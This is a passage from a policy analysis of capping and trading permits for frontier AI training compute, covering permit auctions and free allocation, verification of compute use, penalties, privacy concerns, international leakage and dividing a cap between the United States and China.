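where F(v) is the chance that a random rival values the prize less than it does. Suppose developers' valuations of the prize are spread evenly between zero and $100 million. A developer that values it at $60 million has a 60% chance of winning, and it spends 36 − 18 = $18 million more than the minimum. Averaged over all developers, the extra spending is about $16.7 million each, and the prizes are worth about $33.3 million per developer. So the regulator gives away roughly two dollars' worth of prizes for each extra dollar spent on compliance. That might still be cheap if the prize is faster approval, which costs the government little.

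Bornstein and colleagues report that their auction raises compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with a minimum standard alone. These figures come from calculations with assumed valuations, not from the behaviour of real companies. The analysis also assumes that spending more always makes an AI model more compliant and that the regulator can measure compliance accurately. Because the regulator judges finished models, the auction doesn't limit training. A developer whose model fails the test still has the model and could use it internally, or it could be stolen.

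### Selling permits or giving them away

Suppose that instead of holding an auction, the government gives four free permits to A, three to B, two to C and one to D. C then sells one to A, which results in the same allocation as a truthful auction. This is the independence property that Hahn and Stavins described. It requires low transaction costs, companies that try to maximise profit, and no trader large enough to move the price. The number of free permits a company gets also can't depend on what it does later. With about five developers, the condition about large traders is the hardest to meet.

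Even if the same developers end up with the permits, at a price of 45 they keep 450 that the public would have received from a truthful auction. European power companies benefited in this way after 2005, when they got most of their carbon permits for free. A company that burns coal uses up permits it could have sold, so it adds their market price to the price of electricity even if it paid nothing for them. At €20 a tonne, that adds about €17 per megawatt-hour when a coal plant sets the price. A nuclear plant earns the extra €17 too, though it needs no permits.

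Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006), in *CO2 Cost Pass Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector*, estimated that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on 60–100% of the cost of carbon permits. In their model of four countries, free permits gave power companies a windfall of €5.3–7.7 billion a year at €20 a tonne. If all the permits had been auctioned, the industry's total profits would still have risen by €1.7–5.9 billion in the scenarios with strong competition, because electricity prices would have been higher. In the scenarios where large companies used their market power, total profits would have fallen by at most €0.5 billion. But companies that relied heavily on coal would have lost money.

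AI developers would probably pass on less of the permit cost to customers than power plants do. A power plant needs more permits for each extra megawatt-hour, but a developer needs the same number of training permits however many questions its model answers. The permit price therefore doesn't directly raise the cost of each additional answer. Prices could still rise if the cap left customers with fewer good models to choose from.

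Free permits do win political support, which Sijm and colleagues describe as one of their main purposes in the American and European markets. In the example, the developers' training would be worth 863 to them without a cap and 688 with one, so with free permits they would lose 175. With a truthful auction, they would also pay 450 for the permits and lose 625 in total. Developers given free permits might still oppose the cap, but less fiercely. A government could start by giving most of the permits away and auction a larger share each year, on a schedule written into the law so that developers couldn't easily lobby to delay it.

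Bornstein and Bedi favour free allowances for another reason, that companies might move abroad if they had to pay. CE Delft's *Does the energy intensive industry obtain windfall profits through the EU ETS* points out that free permits make European companies more competitive only if they don't pass on the permits' market value in their prices. Free permits would also give an AI developer no reason to stay if it could move abroad and still sell them. If it had to stay to receive them, the allocation would depend on its behaviour, and trading might no longer lead to the same result as an auction.

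### Markets in computing time

Investors are already building markets in compute, but these markets don't limit how much compute is used. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) described plans by Paul Milgrom's company Auctionomics and the exchange builder OneChronos to auction computing time. Buyers could ask for an uninterrupted stretch on particular chips, or accept more hours on older ones at a lower price. A combinatorial auction of training permits could use similar bids, though the exchange is meant to attract investment and expand the supply of compute.

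Companies are also preparing futures, which are contracts that fix a price in advance. Suppose a developer needs 10 million chip-hours next spring and buys futures at $2.10 an hour. If the market price rises to $3, the developer pays $30 million for the chips and receives $9 million from the contract. If the price falls to $1.50, the developer pays $15 million for the chips and $6 million on the contract. Either way, it spends $21 million in total. Axios' *Wall Street wants to trade AI compute like oil* reported in July 2026 that CME and the Intercontinental Exchange, two large exchange operators, planned compute futures, pending regulatory approval.

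High compute prices encourage companies to build more data centres, but nobody could respond to high permit prices by making more permits. An idle hour on a chip can't be saved for later, but a government could let developers save permits. If a cap were tight enough to leave chips idle, chip rents would fall, and some of the money that developers now pay to data centres would go to the government instead.

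### Who could authorise a sale?

In the United States, Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law that forbids training above a certain size without a permit, specifies who sets the cap, authorises the auction and decides where the money goes. Such authority can lapse. The FCC's general power to auction spectrum expired on 9 March 2023, after four short extensions. Both parties supported renewing it, but Congress couldn't agree on other provisions in the spectrum bills, such as which frequencies to sell and how to spend the proceeds. Congress restored the power on 4 July 2025, until 30 September 2034.

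The lapse even held up T-Mobile, which spent over $304 million on spectrum in 2022 but could not get the licences until a special law passed in late 2023, according to PhoneArena's *Signed into law, Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill" returns an important power*. A lapse in the power to sell training permits could be more disruptive. If the ban on training without a permit stayed in force, frontier training would stop once developers ran out of permits. If the ban lapsed too, the cap would disappear. Congress should decide in advance which of these would happen, or let the regulator distribute permits by a fixed formula until auctions could resume.

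The 2025 law also shows how a government can come to depend on auction revenue. Congress ordered the sale of 800 MHz of spectrum on a timetable designed to meet budget goals, and the Congressional Research Service reports an official forecast of over $85 billion in revenue by 2034. A Congress that relied on permit revenue might set the cap to raise the most money instead of to keep people safe. That wouldn't always mean a looser cap, since in the original example with truthful bids, an eleventh permit would cut the price to 40 and revenue from 450 to 440.

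The EU would have a harder time finding a legal basis. It adopted the AI Act mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it harmonise rules for the single market. That article excludes fiscal measures, so opponents could argue that it doesn't cover an auction that raises billions. EU tax laws usually need the agreement of every member state. The EU's carbon market is based on its environmental powers, which fit AI training poorly.

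### Could the government cancel permits?

Congress could allow permits to be cancelled without compensation by writing that into law before the first sale. The Clean Air Act describes a sulphur dioxide permit as a limited authorisation to emit, not a property right, and preserves the government's power to end or limit it. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but a developer whose permit came with similar wording would have a weak claim. The claim might be stronger if the developer had paid hundreds of millions of dollars at auction, whereas most power plants got their sulphur permits for free. The law would also need to allow cancellation when the permit holder is bankrupt, because NextWave used bankruptcy to keep the FCC from cancelling its spectrum licences.

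The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires fair compensation when a government deprives people of their possessions, but it also allows laws that regulate how people use their possessions. Courts would have to decide whether cancelling a permit counted as deprivation or regulation. The EU's cancellation of 3.2 billion carbon permits from its reserve doesn't settle the question, because companies had never owned those permits.

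Even where cancellation is legal, the risk of it lowers bids, so the government earns less from the auction. A developer that sees a one-in-five chance of losing a permit worth 100 will bid at most 80 for it. Promising to refund the purchase price would reduce this discount, though a developer that had already bought chips for the run could still lose heavily.

The government could avoid most permit cancellations by selling shares of the cap instead of fixed amounts of compute. A developer with 10% of a cap of 10^27 FLOP could use 10^26. If the government halved the cap, the developer would still own 10% but could use only 5 × 10^25. Every holder would lose the same proportion, and bidders would know about the risk before they paid.

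## Could inspectors tell how much compute a developer had used?

A coal plant in the US sulphur dioxide programme has instruments in its chimney that measure the concentration of the gas and the speed of the exhaust. The plant uses these readings to calculate its hourly emissions, which it reports to the EPA. If an instrument fails for long, the plant has to report a deliberately high estimate for the missing hours, so it can't gain by switching the monitor off. A plant that ends the year short of permits owes a fixed fine for each missing ton and loses permits from the next year, whether or not anyone meant to cheat.

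Existing compute thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and no government has an independent technical way to check those figures.

### What a regulator would need to find out

To enforce a cap, a regulator would need to know where the chips are, how much they ran, whether they were training models or running inference, and whose permits covered the training. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem in a similar way and point out that a scheme is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a cheat will choose the one it is most likely to get past. For example, perfect meters on every registered chip would not detect training in an unregistered data centre.

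Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches: security features in chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think each could eventually verify compliance by itself, so several would back each other up. But they expect a determined state could get around the technical ones until engineers make substantial progress. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table combines the two assessments and groups some methods.

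| Method | What it can show | Who must be trusted | Trade secrets at risk | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and data-centre registers, with inspections | Where chips are and who owns them | Chip makers, buyers, inspectors | Few, mainly total capacity | Inspections yes, a full register soon |
| Cloud companies' records | Who rented which chips and for how long | Cloud companies | Size and timing of projects | Yes, but not for chips developers own |
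| Auditors inside companies | What a run was for and how much compute it used | Auditors, and staff who keep the logs | Anything the auditors read | Yes, but not against skilled deception |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Employees | Few, if questions stay narrow | Yes, with uncertain results |
| Power meters and other sensors | Roughly how hard the chips worked | Makers and installers of the sensors | Few | Rough estimates only |
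| Network monitoring | What data went in and out | Makers of the devices and of the computers that check the data | Many, unless the data stay on site | No |
| Features built into chips | Which programs ran and how many FLOP they used | Chip designers and manufacturers | Few, if the security holds | Not for frontier runs |
| Cryptographic proofs | That a particular computation gave a particular result | Authors of the proof software | Almost none | Not for whole training runs |

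### Finding the chips

A register of chips could begin at the factory. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. The factory would number each chip and record the buyer, and buyers would report where they installed the chip and whether they resold it. Inspectors could then visit data centres, count the chips and compare the total with the register. These visits could start at once if owners let inspectors in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and inspectors could leave cameras to check that no chips disappeared.

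Chips could also help prove their location. A server sends a coded message that only a particular chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Satellites can find undeclared buildings. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee with what the companies had announced, and found inconsistencies. However, satellite images don't show how many chips a building contains.

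The AI Futures Project is optimistic that nearly all the chips could be found. Rodriguez and Cox report its claim that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that their owners could declare. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) similarly estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records should lead to most of the other chips. These figures are forecasts, since nobody has carried out such a search.

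Even the remaining 1.5% could be a lot of compute. If a country owned 10 million H100s and hid 150,000 of them, the hidden chips could repeat the training of Grok 4 in a little over three months, based on the figures used earlier. The AI Futures Project responds that a secret project with so few chips would fall far behind and need more than a decade to reach runaway AI progress. That is somewhat reassuring if the goal is a treaty to prevent superintelligence, but less so if a regulator wants to prevent every large run without permits.

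### Matching compute to permits

The UN's advisers describe a system in which a developer notifies its government before a large run, and the cloud company checks the notification before it provides the chips. A permit system could work the same way. If a developer held 100 permits of 10^24 FLOP each and ordered enough computing time for 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the cloud company would refuse to start the job until the developer bought 20 more.

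The developer and its cloud provider would both report the run, so both would have to lie for a false report to go unnoticed. Many tax authorities check sales taxes this way, by comparing the seller's invoices with the buyer's. Ansari rates cloud records as usable today, since companies already keep them for billing. But several cloud providers might each see only part of a run, so the regulator would have to add their records together. The method also fails where a developer owns its data centres, as Google does, because there are no records except the developer's own.

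Billing records don't show whether a customer was training a model. Software can try to identify training from patterns in power use and network traffic, and Ansari reports 95% accuracy in cooperative settings. If a regulator screened 10,000 jobs, of which 100 were training, and the software was 95% accurate on both kinds, it would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so most of the flagged jobs would not be training. Nobody has systematically tested this software on companies that disguise their work.

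### Employees who might talk

Auditors inside a company can read its logs and ask engineers what a run was for, but they depend on records the company controls. Employees could tell them if those records are false. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff see some of what their employer told the regulator, because an engineer can't flag a false figure without knowing what the company claimed. They also suggest anonymous reporting, rewards and regular in-person meetings.

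OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99^287 ≈ 94%

If only 20 people knew, it would fall to 18%. A company could therefore protect itself by limiting a secret run to a small, loyal group, and small groups will become more capable as AI does more of the engineering. Even so, whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and a regulator could have one running long before it had reliable meters.

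### Measuring the chips from outside

Power meters give an independent check on a company's logs. If the chips drew more electricity than the declared jobs needed, the company would have to explain the difference. But electricity use is only a rough guide to FLOP. With a 5% margin of error, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could do about 6 × 10^25 FLOP of unreported work a year, three times the compute used to train GPT-4. That could hide a complete training run, whereas the same error at a power plant would hide only 5% of its pollution.

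Network taps would be more precise. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every cable into and out of a data centre. Each device computes a hash, a short code that identifies the data passing through. The regulator receives only the hashes, and the company keeps the data. Later the regulator picks some hashes at random, and the company must produce the matching data. The company can't substitute an innocuous file, because changing even one character would change the hash.

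A second computer then repeats the sampled work and checks that the output is the same. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes doing this in a sealed environment that lets out only an answer in a format agreed in advance. Random checks are effective because a developer who cheats has to escape all of them. Suppose a hidden run consisted of 100,000 pieces of work, and inspectors checked one piece in 10,000. If a check always exposed a violation, the chance of missing the whole run would be 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

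The monitoring hardware still needs work. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists unsolved problems with splitting the light signals that travel between chips and with making enough taps for fast networks, and calls for demonstrations. Baker and colleagues think precise checks might need a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

### Meters and proofs inside the chips

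A meter inside each chip would be the closest equivalent to a chimney monitor. The H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and someone who controls the chip's basic software could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in early 2027, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2035. A government could speed this up by replacing older chips, but Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

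New chips might not be secure either. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's relevant security technologies. One of these technologies, confidential computing, lets a regulator test a model without the regulator seeing the model or the developer seeing the test. Ansari found that the H100's version didn't yet work across many chips at once, as it would have to in a frontier training run.

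Researchers have also designed proofs of training. A developer saves copies of its model at intervals, along with the order in which it used the data. A checker picks two consecutive copies and repeats the training between them to see whether the first turns into the second. These methods aren't yet provably secure, and while they can show that a declared run took place, they can't rule out undeclared ones.

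Experts disagree about how soon this could be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The UN's advisers found that estimates for chip-based methods ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

### Plan A's scheme and its critics

Plan A combines several of these methods, partly so that data centres can serve customers but not train models. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first equipment would cost several billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Engineers would remove the fast network between racks of chips and limit the remaining connections. Racks exchange updates at every step of ordinary training, but at 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send one update for a trillion-parameter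 model, at one byte per parameter.

In mid-2026, an outside reviewer who did not claim to be an expert expected the scheme's limits to slow training while doing little harm to customers. The reviewer couldn't say how much training would slow, because there has been little research on training across many racks with so little communication. Regularly wiping the chips' memory would help by erasing most of a rack's training progress, but in an early test a wipe took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. One of the scheme's designers replied that keeping storage drives out of the racks would avoid the leftover data and might cut the wipe time to under an hour.

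The reviewer also doubted that rerunning samples of work would reveal training, since a rerun shows which program ran but not its purpose. The designer answered that data centres would run only approved models and code, so inspectors would only have to check each program against the approved list. The designer agreed that the checking computers might leak trade secrets and users' messages, and called this an open question.

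Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid such leaks, because they confirm the result of a computation without revealing the model. They usually take a lot of compute, and in the reviewer's small test a proof took over a million times as long as the computation itself. The reviewer pointed out that inspectors need proofs only for a random sample. If a data centre used 0.1% of its compute for proofs, it could prove the computation behind one in every billion words or word pieces that its models produced. The designer admitted overlooking this, but had heard from specialists that long conversations could make each proof take thousands of times more compute.

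Better controls on declared data centres would eventually stop helping. If a country hides 1.5% of its chips, the declared ones have about 66 times as much compute. Once the controls slow training there by more than a factor of 66, cheating would be faster on the hidden chips, and money would be better spent on finding them. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests a version of the plan that mainly limits compute instead of algorithms, partly because it would be easier to enforce.

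### How large must the penalty be?

The earlier test for deterrence compared the expected penalty with the cost of the permits a developer avoided buying. Cankaya uses a broader test from cryptography, in which the chance of detection times the loss from being caught must exceed everything the cheater expects to gain.

Suppose a power plant emits 1,000 tons more sulphur dioxide than its permits allow. If permits cost $300 a ton, it saves $300,000. A fine of $2,000 a ton would come to $2 million, which deters the plant if the chance of detection is above 15%. A working chimney monitor detects nearly all excess emissions.

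At the same ratio of fine to permit price, a developer that lacked 500 permits priced at $1 million each would pay a fine of $3.3 billion. If the government had no more permits to sell and the developer expected to earn $10 billion from the model, it would gain $6.7 billion by breaking the cap, even if it were certain to be caught. A fine that works for power plants would therefore not deter this developer.

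The regulator could also ban the developer from using the model. Being caught would then cost $13.3 billion, the fine plus the lost earnings, and cheating wouldn't pay if the chance of detection was above 75%. Three independent methods that each had a 40% chance of detecting the run would together have a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³). That chance would be much lower if the same few employees could defeat all three.

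The regulator would also have to catch the developer quickly. If the developer earned $4 billion first, it could pay the fine and still have $700 million, and it might already have used the model to design a better one. A government could raise the fine to $30 billion, which would lower the required chance of detection to 25%, but a start-up might go bankrupt long before it had paid. Prison sentences for executives would be harder to treat as a business expense. Stopping the run before it finishes would be better still, and cloud companies could do that if the law required them to cut off customers without permits.

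### Checking a rival state

Within its own borders, a government can search offices, demand documents and prosecute people who lie to inspectors. Ansari concludes that domestic reporting and licensing could work with existing tools, whereas treaties need the least developed tools, such as secure chip meters and proofs of training. A national permit market could therefore start years before an international one.

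For inspections between rival governments, Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the government being inspected helps its companies cheat and the inspecting government tries to steal their secrets. Neither side would trust computer chips made by the other, so Cankaya proposes that each check results on hardware it trusts, while guards and sensors watch the equipment. Ansari adds that, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, the equipment has to show that somebody has tampered with it but doesn't have to be impossible to break into.

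Technical faults would also cause false alarms. Cankaya expects the system to check millions of pieces of work a day, so an error rate of one in a million would produce at least one false alarm every day. The agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every alarm as cheating, but if they dismissed them all, a cheat could pass off a real violation as a fault. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning about acting on ambiguous evidence, and wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how an investigation would proceed.

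No court can make a rival superpower pay a fine. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls and abandoning the limits in return as possible responses, all of which also hurt the country that uses them. A rival may doubt that anyone would carry out these threats, which lowers the expected penalty for a violation even if detection is certain.

### Would this be a surveillance state?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared Plan A's chip rules to the US rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections and most other people hardly notice. He was replying to several readers who had called the chip rules an Orwellian dystopia or a global panopticon. He guessed that the rules would move the chip industry from about the middle of US industries to the 95th percentile for annoying regulation. He also noted that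 the US government had already introduced several such controls in January 2026, including identity checks on chip makers' customers, as part of a policy on selling chips to China.

Training one frontier model would take an estimated 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, so governments would have no reason to inspect anyone's laptop. If production of consumer devices roughly doubled, Plan A might extend cap-and-trade to them or require them to use chips that can't train AI. Alexander conceded that the plan's ban on training new models with freely downloadable weights would be a real loss of freedom, though it wouldn't involve searching anyone's computer.

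His reply is convincing about laptops, but he says less about the power governments would gain over AI companies. Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in a data centre. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A domestic permit system could rely on inspections, cloud companies and the courts instead of a remote off-switch.

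Customers' privacy is harder to protect. Alexander points out that Plan A calls for "zero data retention" in consumer AI, meaning that companies wouldn't keep people's conversations. But in Cankaya's system, a company must store the data behind every hash, including what customers typed, for as long as inspectors might ask for it. A government could require companies to delete the data after a week, but inspectors who became suspicious later would have only the hashes.

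## Would training move to countries outside the cap?

A national cap limits training in one country, and some of the training it prevents may take place elsewhere. Economists call this leakage and measure it as

leakage rate = rise in activity outside the cap ÷ fall in activity inside it

Suppose an American cap cuts training in the United States from 100 units to 60, and training elsewhere rises from 30 to 40 as a result. The increase elsewhere offsets 10 of the 40 units cut, so the leakage rate is 25% and world training falls by 30 units. If the rate were above 100%, the cap would increase world training.

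The rate is calculated as if every unit were equally dangerous. If developers abroad were less careful, so that each unit of their training was four times as dangerous, the extra 10 units would cancel the whole benefit of removing 40.

### Three ways for training to leak

A capped developer could move to another country with its researchers and build its future data centres there. It could stay put and rent chips in a foreign data centre. Or foreign rivals could grow because the cap made the developer's models worse or more expensive.

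Renting computing power abroad is the easiest to prevent. If the cap applies to American companies wherever they train, a run in Abu Dhabi needs the same permits as a run in Texas. Relocation is harder to stop, because a company that moves its headquarters and owners abroad may no longer be legally American. No domestic permit rule can limit the growth of foreign rivals, so a government would need trade measures or a treaty.

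A cap could even help those rivals directly. Carbon caps reduce the demand for coal and oil, which lowers world prices and encourages other countries to burn more. Similarly, if a training cap led American developers to buy fewer chips, chip makers would look for buyers elsewhere. The effect would be smaller if American companies used the chips for inference instead.

### What happened with carbon

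*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 25 economic modelling studies of carbon markets and found an average predicted leakage rate of 27%, with estimates from −8% to 90%. A negative rate means that emissions outside the market also fell, for example because cleaner technology spread.

Studies of what companies did in Europe have mostly found less leakage. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014, including 261 that owned plants in the EU carbon market. These companies already operated in several countries, so they could shift production more easily than most. Europe's share of emissions didn't fall at the regulated companies compared with the others, as it should have if the carbon price had pushed emissions abroad. The results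 ruled out a leakage rate above 14%. Regulated companies also cut their emissions outside Europe.

That study could not detect sales lost to a different company abroad. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) looked for such losses in trade data in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* They calculated how much carbon was emitted in making traded goods and tested whether four measures of the policy's strictness had affected net imports or trade between pairs of countries. They found no evidence of leakage either.

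Some electricity generation in the United States did move outside a carbon cap. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative caps carbon dioxide from power plants in several north-eastern states, which can import electricity from neighbours outside the cap. Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in regional environmental policy*, used detailed data on power generation and transmission and found that coal-fired generation fell inside the capped area while gas-fired generation rose in the states around it. Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu (2022), in *California’s cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection*, put the leakage rate implied by these results at about 50%. *Beneficial Leakage* (Fell and Maniloff, 2015), an early draft of the study, had estimated about a quarter. Total emissions still fell, because the gas plants outside were cleaner than the coal plants they replaced.

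California tried to prevent this kind of leakage by making importers of electricity surrender permits as well. But suppliers could send clean power to California and dirty power to everyone else, so that California's imports looked cleaner while total emissions stayed the same. Lo Prete and colleagues simulated the market and got a leakage rate of 96% for 2013. Their estimate from the plants' actual output ranged from 41% to 218%, so total emissions may have fallen or risen.

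### Is Europe a good guide to AI?

European companies had little reason to move. In the study of multinationals, the average permit price was about €10 per tonne of emissions. Making a tonne of steel from iron ore causes roughly two tonnes of emissions, so permits would have added about €20 to the cost of steel that sells for several hundred euros a tonne. Most manufacturers didn't pay even that, because they got free permits, which they would have lost by closing their plants. The European Commission's *Trends in carbon intensity* (2025) reports that free permits still covered nearly half of the emissions from power plants and factories in 2024. Umweltbundesamt (2026), Germany's environment agency, thinks low prices and protections like free permits can explain why researchers have found so little leakage.

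A tight cap on training would cost developers far more. At the hypothetical price used earlier, $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, permits would make a training run the size of Grok 4's roughly 70% more expensive. AI is also more like electricity than steel, because a company can send a model's answers across a border almost instantly and at almost no cost.

The carbon studies also suggest that new investment moves more readily than existing production. Chen and colleagues found clear evidence that companies set up more subsidiaries or invested more outside the areas with carbon markets, even under China's regional trial markets, where permits averaged only about $5 a tonne. German companies with little heavy equipment, which can move more easily, were the most likely to invest abroad. New investment matters especially in AI because the industry grows so fast. If computing capacity doubles every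 six months, three-quarters of it is less than a year old, and a developer could shift most of its training abroad within a year or two without moving any existing chips.

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, modelled a 100-megawatt data centre worth about $10 billion over its life in *The Compute Coalition*, and found that speed matters most in choosing where to build. Opening a year late costs an American data centre about $550 million, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. A typical project takes 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, about 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. A small permit fee would therefore not lead developers to build in Germany instead of the United States.

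But a tight cap would produce a large fee. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 100 megawatts can power about 71,000 H100s, which can do 9 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. If the owner used them only for training, it would need $900 million of permits every year at the invented price. The owner would gain by waiting a year for a site outside the cap, provided the cap wasn't extended to cover it there. War could still deter it from choosing the Gulf. In the Carnegie model, a long conflict involving Iran would move the Emirates from first place to sixth among ten countries.

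### Charging at the border

The EU has begun to replace free permits with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. It covers electricity, iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers and hydrogen. According to ICAP, a company that imports at least 50 tonnes of these goods a year must declare the emissions from making them and surrender certificates to match. The first deadline, for goods imported in 2026, is 30 September 2027. Importers can't buy the certificates until February 2027, but the EU sets the price for each quarter of 2026 before then. The first-quarter price was €75.36 per tonne of CO2e, according to S&P Global's *Brussels confirms first CBAM certificate price for Q1 2026 at Eur75.36/mtCO2e* (2026).

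An importer that brings in 1,000 tonnes of steel from a country with no carbon price would owe about €151,000 at the full rate if making the steel caused 2,000 tonnes of emissions. The EU is phasing the charge in as it withdraws free permits, at 2.5% in 2026 and 5% in 2027, so the importer would owe only about €3,800 for 2026. The charge is too new and too small to show whether it prevents leakage. In the modelling studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border charges and similar measures lowered the leakage rate by about 9 percentage points but didn't eliminate leakage.

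The US government could require foreign developers to surrender permits before selling a model's services to American customers. A model trained abroad with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need 500 permits, the same number as if it were trained in Texas. This would remove the advantage of training abroad for the American market.

Requiring permits for models imported into the United States would not cover a model that a foreign government or company used itself, which may be the more dangerous case. Developers could also copy California's electricity suppliers by selling Americans a small model that needed few permits and selling the large one everywhere else. And if anyone could download a model's weights, there would be no border checkpoint at which to require permits.

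### Where the chips are

An American cap would cover most of the world's AI computing at first, which would limit leakage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the United States hosted about 75% of high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5%. Google alone held about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. If the cap displaced work that used 30% of the world's compute, the rest of the world would have only 25% to run it on, and most of that would already be in use.

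New data centres could ease this limit within a few years. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes a May 2025 agreement to build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and allow the Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Even if these chips were no faster than H100s, one year's imports could repeat Grok 4's training in about 29 days.

The United States can influence where chips go because American companies design most of the best ones. It banned exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in each of the next three years, though smugglers still got some through. A January 2025 rule would also have capped exports to most other countries, but the Trump administration withdrew it. By January 2026 the government had a policy allowing some chip sales to China. Approving more exports while capping training at home would make it easier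 for training to move abroad.

China's own chips are still a weak substitute for Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the world's largest. A training run that took a month at Colossus 2 would take more than a year at Horinger. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares only two sites, so it doesn't measure the overall gap between the two countries.

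### Would a US limit hand China the lead?

The AI Futures Project argues that slower progress in the United States would also slow Chinese developers, because they learn from American models and algorithms. It estimates that the American lead is about four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped altogether.

A cap would slow American developers without stopping them, and these two estimates suggest how much it could slow them before China began to catch up. If China took 12 months to close a six-month gap while American developers were stopped, it would be moving at half the usual American pace, so a cap that halved the American pace would leave the gap unchanged. The same calculation gives a third of the usual American pace for a four-month gap and two-thirds for an eight-month gap. Both estimates are judgements rather than measurements,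 and a developer that quickly reaches the frontier by copying may find it much harder to go further.

The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to stop a determined government from stealing their models, so racing ahead might give China the same capabilities soon afterwards. If companies trained more slowly and improved their security in the meantime, the United States could end up with a larger lead over China. The group also expects that the United States could speed up again if China was about to overtake it. That is more plausible under a cap on training than under a cap on building chips, because developers could switch existing chips from inference back to training within days, whereas a new data centre takes two years to build.

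Many people in Washington would see this as a reckless bet. Egan argues that an advantage in compute grows over time, because the country with the most chips can train the best models and run the experiments that make the next ones more efficient. She warns that the American lead may be short-lived. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, so an AI race led by one would carry a higher risk of catastrophic accidents. They were writing about chips and data centres, not a cap, but anyone who accepts their reasons will want strong evidence that China would slow down too before agreeing that the United States should go first.

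DeepSeek's R1 supports both sides. It matched OpenAI's o1 a little more than four months after o1's release, and many people believe DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's work. If it did, slowing OpenAI would leave Chinese developers with less to learn from. But R1 also shows that the United States has few months to spare. Even the AI Futures Project thinks a domestic slowdown could gain at most a year or so, while an international one could gain years or even decades.

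### Dividing an international cap

Leakage falls sharply when the right countries join. One modelling study that Chen and colleagues cite found that the leakage EU climate policy causes through lost competitiveness would drop from 28% to 3% if China took part. For AI, an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the developers that matter, but the two countries would have to agree on how to divide the cap between them.

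The obvious rules give very different answers. The table divides a world cap of 100 units using rough current figures.

| Rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 75 | Under 25 |
| Population | 4 | 17 |
| Economic output | 26 | 17 |

A rule based on capacity rewards whoever has built the most and encourages everyone to build more before the agreement starts. Negotiators could prevent that rush by using capacity from an earlier year. But if capacity doubles every six months, the industry had only one-sixteenth of today's capacity two years ago, and a country that started late would never accept that baseline.

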